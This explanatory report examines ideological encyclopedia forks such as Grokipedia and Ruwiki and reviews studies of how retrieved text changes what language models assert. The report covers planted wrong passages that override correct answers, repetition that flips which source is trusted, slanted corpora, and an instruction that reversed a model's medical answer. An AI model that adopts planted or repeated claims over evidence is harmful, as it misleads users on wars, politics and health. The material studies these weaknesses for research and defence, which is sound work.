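Nearly all of this evidence depends on judgments by language models, which may be politically biased. Comparing two articles about the same person reduces this problem, since a model that rates all Republicans harshly will do so in both versions. The comparison does not correct for a model that detects conservative phrasing more readily than liberal phrasing.

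Grok gave Grokipedia an average bias score of 0.42 and Wikipedia 0.38, the narrowest gap of the four judges. It is reassuring that Grok still rated Grokipedia as more biased, since one would expect a model to be lenient towards its own writing.

A more serious weakness is that classifiers confuse a subject with an opinion about it. Eibl and colleagues used a classifier that labelled a factual sentence about the deaths in the Sandy Hook school shooting as left-leaning, and a factual sentence about a Czech constitutional amendment on armed self-defence as right-leaning.

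The same thing happens in Koch and Posztos's opening example. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia adds that DeWine is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1. "Pro-life" is the movement's name for itself, so the phrase is somewhat slanted, but it also describes DeWine accurately. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one.

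The size of the reported bias is uncertain because the four judges differ so much in strictness. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, although most disagreements were by a single step.

The direction of the difference between the two encyclopedias is more reliable than its size, at least for American conservatives. Koch and Posztos checked their result without using a language model, by counting phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress. These phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but no more common in its biographies of Democrats. The claim that both encyclopedias lean left is much weaker, because it depends on where the developers of a newspaper classifier happened to set the midpoint.

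### Is it accurate?

To test accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski took the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia and extracted up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia version. A language model then compared each claim with the Wikipedia article, and separately with pages from 133 selected websites.

When checked against Wikipedia, 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims were true, 1.8% were false and 19.1% could not be verified. Against the other websites, the figures were 73.4%, 1.7% and 24.9%. Articles that a model had written from memory did somewhat better, with 0.8% of claims false and 13.3% unverifiable against Wikipedia. The comparison reflects poorly on Grokipedia, which has two dozen or more footnotes per page, but Saeed and Razniewski themselves built the system that wrote the articles from memory.

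The test cannot show whether Grokipedia is less accurate than Wikipedia, because it treated Wikipedia as correct. It would count Grok's correction of a Wikipedia mistake as false, and a new fact Grok found as unverifiable. The "false" label is also the least dependable. In a check of 99 verdicts, the model labeled 33 claims false, while a human annotator labeled only 24 false.

A low error rate on famous subjects may not extend to obscure ones. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia article about the career of Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, or one every 175 words. Grok seemed to have invented seven of them. A second article merged Adair with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. Both articles were labelled "fact-checked by Grok". One person's biography is a tiny sample, but Adair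 could recognise errors that an automated check of ten claims would miss. A retrieval system that fetched the merged biography could report, with a citation, that the founder of PolitiFact once managed the Chicago White Sox.

### The case in its favour

Adair still thinks that Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. Wikipedia's article about him has no errors and is only 700 words long, but it dwells on trivial events, neglects larger ones and contains no criticism. Grokipedia's article is repetitive, explaining PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, but it includes details from obscure websites, and Adair found that Grok can add balance where an article needs it. His comparison is good evidence for using a model to find material, but weaker evidence for publishing the model's writing without an editor.

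Breadth is another advantage. In less than a year, Grokipedia grew to a size that the English Wikipedia took about two decades to reach. An article on a subject that nobody else covers can be valuable to a retrieval system, but it can also fill a data void with errors that no other source contradicts. No one has published a measurement of how often either happens.

The argument that Grokipedia has better sources than Wikipedia is only partly right. Government documents make up a larger share of its citations, which helps with laws and statistics but is less reassuring when a government is describing its own war. For heavily edited articles, a count of individual citations contradicts the claim that Grokipedia is more academic.

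Some of Grokipedia's summaries are easier to use than Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David lists her films in one very long sentence, while Grokipedia's has a short summary and a table. This does not seem typical. Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri compared 17,790 pairs of much-edited articles from the two encyclopedias and found that Grokipedia's were usually longer and had more complex sentences. Digital Watch summarises the study in *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*, and PsyPost covers it in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*.

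Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart later attracted more readers and editing. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more.

### Copy, project or new kind of work

Triedman and Mantzarlis asked whether Grokipedia was a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia or an ideological project, and concluded, with qualifications, that it was both. The launch version also largely meets the three tests for an ideological fork. It drew on Wikipedia's text, it mainly rewrote contested subjects, and its owner had announced a political purpose.

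"Derivative copy" describes most of that version well, though even at launch the label fitted an article on a power station much better than one on media bias. It is also becoming less accurate. Mehdizadeh and colleagues observe that recent versions appear to depend less directly on Wikipedia's wording, and Koch and Posztos mention an apparent partial rewrite in March 2026.

Musk's stated aim and the consistent shift in articles about the right justify the term "ideological project". It is less clear that anyone designed the particular slant researchers have measured. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which could happen without any instruction to favour conservatives. They also tested whether Republicans got better treatment in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. The extra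 shift was 0.016, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 58 politicians.

Grokipedia is a "new kind of reference work" in how it is made, though not yet in its quality. Readers can suggest changes, but one model writes the articles and chooses the sources. Saeed and Razniewski showed how much control this could give a publisher by telling models to write as a neutral scientist, a left-leaning author or a conservative one. On Dutch colonial rule in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning version used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, and the conservative version contained more about development. On quantum physics, the instruction made little difference. The share of checkable claims that were true (precision) differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two versions, so a fact-check would hardly have revealed the change.

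Ruwiki's editors had to go through its articles one at a time, whereas the owner of a machine-written encyclopedia can change one instruction and have the model rewrite every article. The new version would appear at the same address as the version a developer had already approved.

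## How the retrieved text changes what a model asserts

A rewritten article affects an assistant's answer only if the model uses it, which it can do in different ways. For example, a system might retrieve passages about Arden, the invented town where police shot demonstrators.

- **Override:** The model learned in training that 12 people died. The retrieved passage gives the number as two, and so does the answer.
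- **Source weighing:** Two passages give different numbers, one under the interior ministry's name and one under a local resident's. The answer gives the ministry's number.
- **Selection:** Every retrieved fact is true, but a short answer has room for only some of them. It mentions the demonstrators' guns and leaves out the wounds in the victims' backs.

Ruwiki's edits could affect a model's answers in any of these ways. Placing a Ukrainian bay in the "Kherson region of Russia" could override something the model learned in training. Deleting the reason a politician was sanctioned removes a fact the model might have selected.

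### When a passage overrides memory

In *RAG-Stress* (a different work from *RAGSTRESS*), Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a wrong passage replaces a model's correct answer. They first asked each of 15 systems a set of questions without documents to find which ones it answered correctly. They then supplied documents in which they had changed one statement to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of the correctly answered questions on which the system switched to that wrong answer.

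The models also received either a soft or a strict instruction. The soft one let a model rely on prior knowledge when that knowledge conflicted with the documents. The strict one told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. In one case, a model answered "Tomb Raider" from memory and then read a passage edited to support "Uncharted". It kept its answer under the soft instruction and changed it under the strict one.

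| Systems, tested on trivia questions | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial and other models reached through an API | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer on 20% of questions under the strict instruction and 8% under the soft one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 16% and 6%, respectively. When the documents were accurate, the choice of instruction changed each group's average accuracy by at most half a point.

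This is bad news for an assistant that consults only one encyclopedia, because its developer would probably choose something like the strict instruction.

The three groups in the table are not strictly comparable. Each system was tested only on questions it had answered correctly from memory, so a system that answered more of them correctly may have been tested on harder ones. Zhou and colleagues also used trivia and multi-step factual questions, not political disputes. Like many of Ruwiki's edits, theirs replace one name with another of the same kind. But a model may have learned from training that Crimea's status is disputed, and so may treat retrieved claims about Crimea more cautiously than claims about video games.

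### When the passages carry names

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a source's name affects which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. They invented people, places and organisations so that the models could not know the answers. They then made 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same invented subject but differed in a single detail, such as a person's nationality. The models had to choose between the two versions, first with no sources named and then with a source attached to each.

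The score measures how much the probability of an answer changes when the source names are added. If a model gives one nationality a 50% probability without names, and 62% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other, the agency's advantage is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour answers in certain positions.

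Overall, 13 open models favoured claims from governments most, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models favoured both governments and newspapers over both individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured a claim with any named source over one marked as having no source. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

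If two passages disagree about civilian deaths in a war, a ranking with governments at the top could favour the party with the strongest reason to lie. However, a passage from Ruwiki would probably reach the model under the encyclopedia's name, not the names of the government websites it cites. Schuster and colleagues did not test encyclopedias, so their ranking includes neither Wikipedia nor Ruwiki.

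Repeating a claim could reverse which source the models favoured. In one test, a government agency supported one answer, and a table supporting the other appeared twice, under the names of two social media users. All 13 models then favoured the users' answer, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The shift was only 6.2 points when a single table carried both users' names, but 30.0 points when the same user's table appeared twice, although no one else had backed the claim. The models were responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of sources.

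Repetition matters for encyclopedias because so many sites copy them. A broad search might return Wikipedia's wording three times, from Wikipedia, a mirror and Grokipedia, but a fork's altered version only once. Repetition would then favour Wikipedia's version, whether or not it was right. It could also favour pro-Kremlin claims, because the Pravda network publishes the same material on many sites.

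Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This retraining, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. A developer could also delete duplicates before they reach the model, although real copies are seldom identical.

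The test forced a choice between two answers, which a real assistant can avoid. In a further test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was the right response when no sources were named. Eight of the 13 models still gave that option a probability below 10%. Asking a model which sources it trusts cannot reliably replace such tests, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the models' stated view of which source was more credible significantly contradicted their behaviour.

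### Choosing among true facts

To study selection, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, built PoliFrameQA, a test with 1,907 questions about American political news. Each question comes with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article, as rated by AllSides, and any one of the three is enough to answer it. "Centre" describes the outlet's relative position and does not mean that the article is neutral.

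GPT-4o-mini first answered each question from each article separately. Another model split these answers into about 71,400 individual facts. A fact counted as shared if it appeared in the answers from at least two articles. Otherwise, it counted as specific to one side. Software then labelled about 5,200 of the facts specific to one side as biased because including them might sway readers, even if they were true.

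The model under test reads all three articles and writes one answer, which gets three scores:

- Coverage = neutral facts that the answer includes / all neutral facts in the pool
- BiasRatio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer
- SBias for one side = that side's biased facts in the answer / all of that side's biased facts

The neutral pool contains the shared facts and the side-specific facts not labelled biased, with duplicates removed. Suppose three articles on the Arden shooting yield ten neutral facts, two biased facts from the left, one from the centre and two from the right. A model writes an answer with eight facts: five neutral facts, one biased fact from the left and two from the right.

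- Coverage is 5/10, or 50%.
- BiasRatio is 3/8, or 37.5%.
- SBias is 1/2 for the left (50%), 0/1 for the centre (0%) and 2/2 for the right (100%).

Neither score is sufficient on its own. A model could get a perfect BiasRatio by writing one neutral sentence, but its Coverage would then be very low.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias left | SBias centre | SBias right | Right minus centre, in points (95% interval) |
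|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% | 3.1 (−1.3 to 7.5) |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% | 0.9 (−3.5 to 5.3) |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 2.7 (−1.6 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 1.8 (−2.7 to 6.1) |

The models clearly pass on biased facts, repeating about half or more of those in the pool. The evidence that they favour one side is weak. Lai and colleagues conclude that models consistently amplify biased facts from the right more than those from the centre, but every confidence interval on that gap includes zero, so no single model shows a statistically significant difference.

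The gap has the same sign in all four models, which Lai and colleagues treat as a consistent tendency. But the models answered the same questions from the same articles, so the four results are not independent confirmations. When the researchers regenerated answers to 100 questions with different random seeds, two of the three models tested had a negative gap in at least one run.

Lai and colleagues do not compare SBias with Coverage, but doing so may reveal more about amplification. The four models in the table repeated biased facts about as often as neutral ones, or somewhat more often. Qwen3 32B, a larger model from 2025, covered 35% of neutral facts but repeated between 51% and 65% of each side's biased facts. The comparison is rough because newer models paraphrase more, which makes matches harder to find, possibly more so for one kind of fact than the other.

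Newer and larger models were not consistently less biased. Lai and colleagues compared eight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 500 of the questions, and BiasRatio ranged from 7.9% to 12.0%. It was 10.0% for both Qwen2 7B and the newer Qwen3 8B, but rose from 7.9% for Llama 2 7B to 11.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A version of Llama 3.1 about nine times larger scored 12.0%. A similar increase in the size of Qwen2.5 lowered BiasRatio from 11.5% to 9.0% but raised SBias for all three sides. The largest model has 72 billion parameters and the newest dates from 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

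All these scores depend on what counts as a biased fact. Annotators who labelled a sample agreed with one another only moderately. The software agreed with their majority slightly better than a single annotator did, but its cut-off was a matter of judgement. Lowering the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 would have increased the number of biased facts by 1,731, or a third.

### Why debiasing mostly removed information

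Lai and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias. Two changed only the prompt: one defined left, centre and right-leaning reporting and asked for balance, and the other briefly asked for neutrality. The other two retrained the model on pairs of answers, one less biased than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly raises the probability of the less biased answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on human ratings, but here a second model, trained on the same pairs, scored the answers.

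| Model and method | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias left | SBias centre | SBias right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
| Definitions in the prompt | 43.7% | 7.0% | 59.0% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| Request for neutrality | 43.7% | 6.7% | 58.9% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 62.3% |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 57.4% | 62.7% | 60.9% |
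| Qwen2 7B, unchanged | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Definitions in the prompt | 44.8% | 7.1% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Request for neutrality | 42.8% | 6.7% | 62.0% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| DPO | 20.6% | 2.4% | 63.5% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

Every method lowered Coverage. Only the definitions, used with Qwen2, lowered SBias for all three sides. SBias improved by at most 4.6 points, which is less than each score's margin of error of 5 to 6 points, and Coverage fell by 9 points.

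It is puzzling that DPO cut BiasRatio by about two-thirds for Llama 2 and three-quarters for Qwen2 but raised SBias for every side. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the models saying less, but shorter answers alone would raise BiasRatio. For example, three of the eight facts in the Arden answer were biased. Cutting the answer to four facts while keeping those three would leave SBias unchanged and raise BiasRatio from 37.5% to 75%.

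BiasRatio is the share of an answer's facts that are biased, so if a model repeats more biased facts in an answer, the ratio can fall only if the answer also contains more facts in total. The pool has about 2.7 biased facts per question, and Llama 2 repeated roughly 60% of them, or 1.6, after DPO. An answer with 1.6 biased facts would need more than 60 facts in total to have a BiasRatio of 2.6%. Lai and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, or about 190 words, and their models produced 20 to 24 facts per 100 words. If the cap also applied after DPO, an answer could contain at most about 45 facts.

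Averaging could explain part of the discrepancy, because SBias gives a question with one biased fact as much weight as a question with six. Suppose only one side has biased facts, and a model is answering two questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one biased fact | Repeats 0 of 1 | Repeats 1 of 1, in an answer of 10 facts |
| Question with six biased facts | Repeats 6 of 6, in an answer of 20 facts | Repeats 1 of 6, in an answer of 10 facts |
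| Average SBias | 50% | 58% |
| Average BiasRatio | 15% | 10% |

Average SBias rises here even though the answers contain two biased facts instead of six. But the real questions average less than one biased fact per side, which leaves little room for such an effect, so it probably cannot account for a fall of two-thirds. The length of the DPO answers would help settle this, but Lai and colleagues do not report it. Coverage clearly fell, but the low BiasRatio is not good evidence that DPO taught the models to filter out biased facts.

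Adding another source worked about as well as some of the prompts. When Lai and colleagues added a passage from a web search before the three articles, BiasRatio fell by 1.3 points for Llama 2 and 0.8 for Qwen2. SBias fell for every side in both models, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. Coverage barely changed for Llama 2 but fell by 3.6 points for Qwen2.

All these tests give the model facts from three sides. A model that retrieves text only from a fork cannot select a fact that the fork's editors deleted, unless it learned the fact in training and the prompt allows facts from outside the retrieved text.

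### Replacing the whole corpus

The retrieval experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* changes the whole corpus. The researchers asked a model 720 questions, in English and the claimants' languages, about the same 251 disputed territories that Li and colleagues had used to test Wikipedia passages. The model had to choose which country each territory belongs to. The researchers gave it state media articles from the claimant countries and compared its answers with those it gave using Wikipedia or no documents.

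Some runs used the outlets' English-language articles, published mainly for foreign readers, and others used articles for readers at home. The researchers also varied which countries' outlets the system searched. With single-country retrieval, it searched only Russian outlets for a question in Russian and only Ukrainian outlets for one in Ukrainian. With pooled retrieval, it searched outlets from all the claimants for every question.

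Retrieving documents from only one country made answers depend more on the language of the question. The researchers compared how often answers in the controlling country's language and answers in the other claimants' languages matched Wikipedia's. With English-language state media, one rate was more than twice the other (a relative difference above 100%) for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R 35B.

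The articles written in English for foreigners made the answers differ more than those written for domestic readers did. The English articles may be more slanted, or models may adopt claims more readily from English text. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a reason to test English-language editions such as BaiduWiki.

Pooled retrieval made answers more consistent across languages for every model and both kinds of article, but it also gave the lowest scores on what the researchers call factuality. State media lowered that score in 8 of 16 settings, made little difference in 6 and raised it in 2. Wikipedia passages raised it in 7 of 8 settings.

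"Factuality" here means that the model's English answer agrees with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied both the retrieved documents and the reference answers, so any model that follows its documents would probably score higher. If the reference answers had come from Russian state media, retrieving Russian state media would probably have raised the score. A lower score shows that the answers agreed less with Wikipedia, which doesn't establish that they became false. The parties disagree about who owns some of the territories, and critics dispute Wikipedia's authority on such subjects.

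The results still show that the choice of corpus changes which country a model names. The finding about consistency comes from comparing a model's answers with one another, so it does not depend on the answer key, but answers that agree can still be wrong.

The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four date from 2024, and the researchers leave tests of newer models to later work. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, which may resist state media better or search more widely. But Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists, since the much newer GPT-5.6 still dropped a correct answer in 8% of cases even when free to keep it.

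### Medical articles with a point of view

Two related studies on COVID-19 treatments use a corpus of about 1,100 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. Just over 100 promote treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest follow accepted medical standards. The researchers identified contrasting outlooks by analysing which words occur together, and used the 30 articles that represented those outlooks most strongly.

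In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions with and without passages from these articles. They turned the answers and the articles into vectors to measure how similar the answers were to the articles. For articles that endorse disputed treatments, retrieval raised the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.87. Similarity also rose by 0.01 to 0.10 for four of the other five outlooks, and stayed at 0.78 for the fifth, articles that emphasise research ethics.

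This is weak evidence that the models adopted a point of view. The prompt with retrieval restricted them to the supplied passages, so their answers were bound to resemble those passages. The score also cannot distinguish support for a drug from criticism of it, because similar vectors mainly reflect a shared subject. The paper's text and table also conflict on which differences were statistically significant.

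A more telling example in the paper involved no retrieval. Asked about hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin, Gemini 2.0 answered that the evidence did not support the treatment. When the researchers told it to reflect a particular outlook and described that outlook and its typical vocabulary, it answered that the combination could be effective. A developer's instructions can thus reverse a medical answer without any change to the documents.

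Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, repeated the comparison of answers with and without retrieval at five settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Answers with retrieval resembled the articles more at every setting. The researchers also told GPT-4o-mini to stay strictly neutral and not to reflect the outlook of the supplied texts. Its answers then resembled the articles less, but the drop was larger in vocabulary than in meaning. The researchers acknowledge that similarity scores may be inadequate and that people may need to judge the answers.

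### Correcting the slant through the embedding model

A developer can also change which passages reach the model. Kim and colleagues, who retrained an embedding model to retrieve more conservative passages, scored each part of the system from −1 (entirely liberal) to 1 (entirely conservative). They summarised the relationship in a formula:

system bias = *s* × embedding model's bias + language model's bias + *ε*

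Here *s* is the system's sensitivity to the embedding model, and *ε* stands for everything else, such as the quality and relevance of the passages. The formula suggests that balanced retrieval is not enough to produce balanced answers if the language model leans to one side. A system built on Llama 3.1 8B gave balanced answers when the embedding model had a conservative bias of 0.40. With Mistral 7B, the bias had to be 0.53.

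The formula describes how a system's bias changes better than it predicts where that bias starts. Llama 3.1 405B alone scored −0.81, but a system built on it was balanced when the embedding model's bias was only 0.04. If *s* is no more than 1, the embedding model contributed at most 0.04, so *ε* must have been nearly 0.8. Some effect of reading the passages, other than their average slant, had therefore moved the answers most of the way to the middle.

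Kim and colleagues also varied the slant of the corpus, using 2,564 political documents, half liberal and half conservative. The slant of the answers changed linearly with the slant of the corpus for the original embedding model and for one adjusted to give balanced answers, but not for one they had retrained very heavily. The adjusted model kept the answers close to balanced when the corpus shifted slightly.

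The same approach may not offset a fork's slant, because an embedding model only ranks existing passages and cannot retrieve a paragraph that the fork's editors deleted. Even if the answers are balanced on average, individual answers can still be slanted.

### The experiment that would isolate a fork

None of these studies swaps Wikipedia for a fork while keeping everything else the same. The state media experiment comes closest, but news articles differ from encyclopedia articles in style and length as well as in outlook. Any of these differences might have affected the answers.

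A fork allows a cleaner test because most of its text is identical to the original's. Researchers could pair each article that Ruwiki's editors altered with the last version both sites shared, then ask the same questions with each version, keeping the embedding model, the prompt and the language model unchanged. Articles that Ruwiki left alone would serve as a control, since any difference in those answers would come from chance. Researchers would have to ask every question several times to measure that variation.

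The test would need two kinds of retrieval. In one, the researchers would give the model matching passages from each encyclopedia to see how it responds to the changed words. In the other, the system would search each encyclopedia itself, which would also show how the edits and deletions change what it finds.

The researchers would need to test the effect of the source's name separately from the effect of the text, because Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that a model might respond differently to the same sentence when it is labeled "Wikipedia" than when it is labeled "Ruwiki". They could show each text under its own site's name, under the other site's name and with no name. They should also ask each question without documents, to see what the model answers from its training alone, and repeat the test with strict and soft instructions.

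The researchers would need a measure of success other than agreement with Wikipedia. They could check verifiable statements against primary evidence. To measure omissions, they could list the facts in the Wikipedia and forked versions and count how many from each appear in the answer, much as PoliFrameQA does. This would show which facts were missing from the answers because of the fork, though people would still have to judge whether each one belonged there.

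How often the fork changes a model's answers would depend largely on which questions are asked. Suppose that an altered passage changes the answer 20% of the time, about the rate at which GPT-5.6 switched to a wrong answer under the strict instruction. Ruwiki's editors had altered the text of 0.96% of articles by 2023, and those articles drew 9.6% of page views on the Russian Wikipedia. If every question about an altered article retrieved the altered passage, the fork would change about 2 answers in 1,000 for questions about random articles, 19 for questions asked in proportion to page views, and 200 for questions about altered articles only.

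## How far such sources reach public assistants

The estimate of 200 changed answers in 1,000 assumed the assistant always retrieves the fork's passage. An assistant that searches the open web may find Wikipedia, a newspaper or a government website instead. Outsiders cannot see what it retrieves, so they send it questions and count the sources it cites. Most published counts concern Grokipedia.

### Counting citations

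In January 2026, the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, just over a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that the citations came in answers on obscure subjects, such as Iran's political institutions and its Basij paramilitary force. ChatGPT did not cite the site in answers about HIV/AIDS or the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that Grokipedia's content appeared in Claude's answers, and that ChatGPT sometimes seemed to use it without listing it. The test was small and reporters chose the questions, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia for ordinary users.

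Search marketing companies send assistants millions of prompts, record the cited pages, and sell the data to clients who want to appear in the answers. Storyboard18, a marketing news site, repeats figures that The Verge gathered from several of these companies. In a sample of 13.6 million prompts, Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers. ChatGPT cited the English Wikipedia about 2.9 million times in the same sample. Another company, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations each day.

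*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports a broader Ahrefs count, published that March, covering ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI products. Two later counts cover only Wikipedia. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* draws on 977 accounts and five AI providers, and *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), an academic paper, compares American and Chinese assistants.

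| Count | Base | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, early 2026 | ChatGPT, 13.6 million prompts | 263,000 answers | 2.9 million citations |
| Profound, early 2026 | ChatGPT's citations per day | 0.01–0.02% | Not given |
| Ahrefs, March 2026 | Citations across several AI systems | 356,200 | 24.9 million |
| Limy, to August 2026 | 7.6 billion citations, five providers | Not given | 0.39% |
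| *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* | ChatGPT's citations | Not given | 3.2%, the most of any site |

### Why the counts disagree

Ahrefs' first figure for Grokipedia is based on the number of answers that cite it, while Profound's is based on the number of citations. An answer that cites Grokipedia and nine other pages counts as one answer citing Grokipedia, but only a tenth of its citations are to Grokipedia. Assistants also differ in how many pages they cite per answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages and Gemini cited 10.1.

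This difference explains only part of the gap. If each of Ahrefs' prompts produced one answer, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in 1.9% of answers. That would be about 1% of all citations with two citations per answer, or about 0.2% with ten. Profound's highest estimate of this share is 0.02%.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the rest. A company that tracks brands will ask many questions about products, and an assistant rarely needs an encyclopedia to recommend a product. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites. Wikipedia's share could therefore be 0.39% in one sample and 3.2% in another, and both counts could be correct. None of these samples shows how often assistants cite either encyclopedia when people ask about wars, elections or disputed territory.

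Citation counts also depend on which assistants are sampled. In Ahrefs' early figures, Grokipedia appeared in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers and 567 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Perplexity cited it twice. Wikipedia received about 11 times as many citations as Grokipedia in the ChatGPT sample and 70 times as many in the March count. This does not necessarily mean that Grokipedia lost ground, because most of Wikipedia's citations in March came from AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, which the ChatGPT sample did not include.

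Law also estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as much traffic as Grokipedia. Because AI answers cited Wikipedia only 70 times as often, Law concluded that Grokipedia has more influence on AI answers than on human readers. That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, compared two commercial platforms' estimates of visits to the same new web pages and found that they differed by factors of 7.5 to 27. The platforms mostly agreed on which parts of a website were more popular, so their rankings are more trustworthy than their totals.

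Citation counts also depend on the month in which they were taken. seoClarity, another marketing company, found that ChatGPT began citing far fewer sources in March 2026 and returned towards its earlier level in May. Limy's figures show Wikipedia's share dropping abruptly between March and April. The early counts for Grokipedia probably come from near its peak. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reports that the site surged and then fell in Google's search results, AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT. According to an August update to the article, the drops were continuing.

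That month, DiResta and Robertson still relied on Ahrefs' March total in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026). They also found no sign that any Grokipedia article had changed since 24 April, so an assistant that still retrieves the site may give outdated answers.

OpenAI told The Verge that ChatGPT "clearly shows which sources informed a response through citations", and that users can judge those sources for themselves. Perplexity said it focuses on accuracy and the quality of its sources. Google had not commented, xAI did not respond, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record.

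Grokipedia is one of many machine-written sources that assistants cite. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Blocking Grokipedia would therefore remove only a small part of the machine-written text that reaches these assistants.

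American assistants are also a poor guide to how far state-compliant encyclopedias reach. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found that Qwen, a Chinese assistant, cited Baidu's website most often, in 10.1% of its citations. Those citations may include Baidu Baike pages, but a count by website doesn't show how many. The table has no counts for Ruwiki, which is most likely to matter in Russian-language assistants.

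### When few other sources exist

The Guardian's questions suggest that Grokipedia appears mostly in answers about obscure subjects. BrightEdge, another company that tracks AI answers, told The Verge much the same, saying that Grokipedia is typically used for definitions and encyclopedic explanations. One reason may be that such subjects are data voids, on which few good documents exist.

Suppose that 200 web pages cover the shelling of a monastery, and two of them repeat a false account of who did it. A system that picked ten of those pages at random would have about a 10% chance of reading at least one of the false ones. Now suppose that only five pages mention an alleged secret laboratory in a small town, and four of them repeat a false claim about it. The same system would read all five, including the four false ones. Real systems rank pages instead of picking them at random, but they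 can still choose only from the pages that exist.

A data void can also exist for an assistant but not for a person. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news websites bar AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, so a newspaper may have published a correction that any reader can open but the assistant cannot fetch.

An ideological fork is most likely to be retrieved on subjects that it covers and few other sites do. Grokipedia probably covers many such subjects, while a fork that mostly copies Wikipedia covers few in the same language.

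### Flooding or missing alternatives

Researchers have studied data voids most closely in connection with the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. They disagree about why chatbots repeat its claims.

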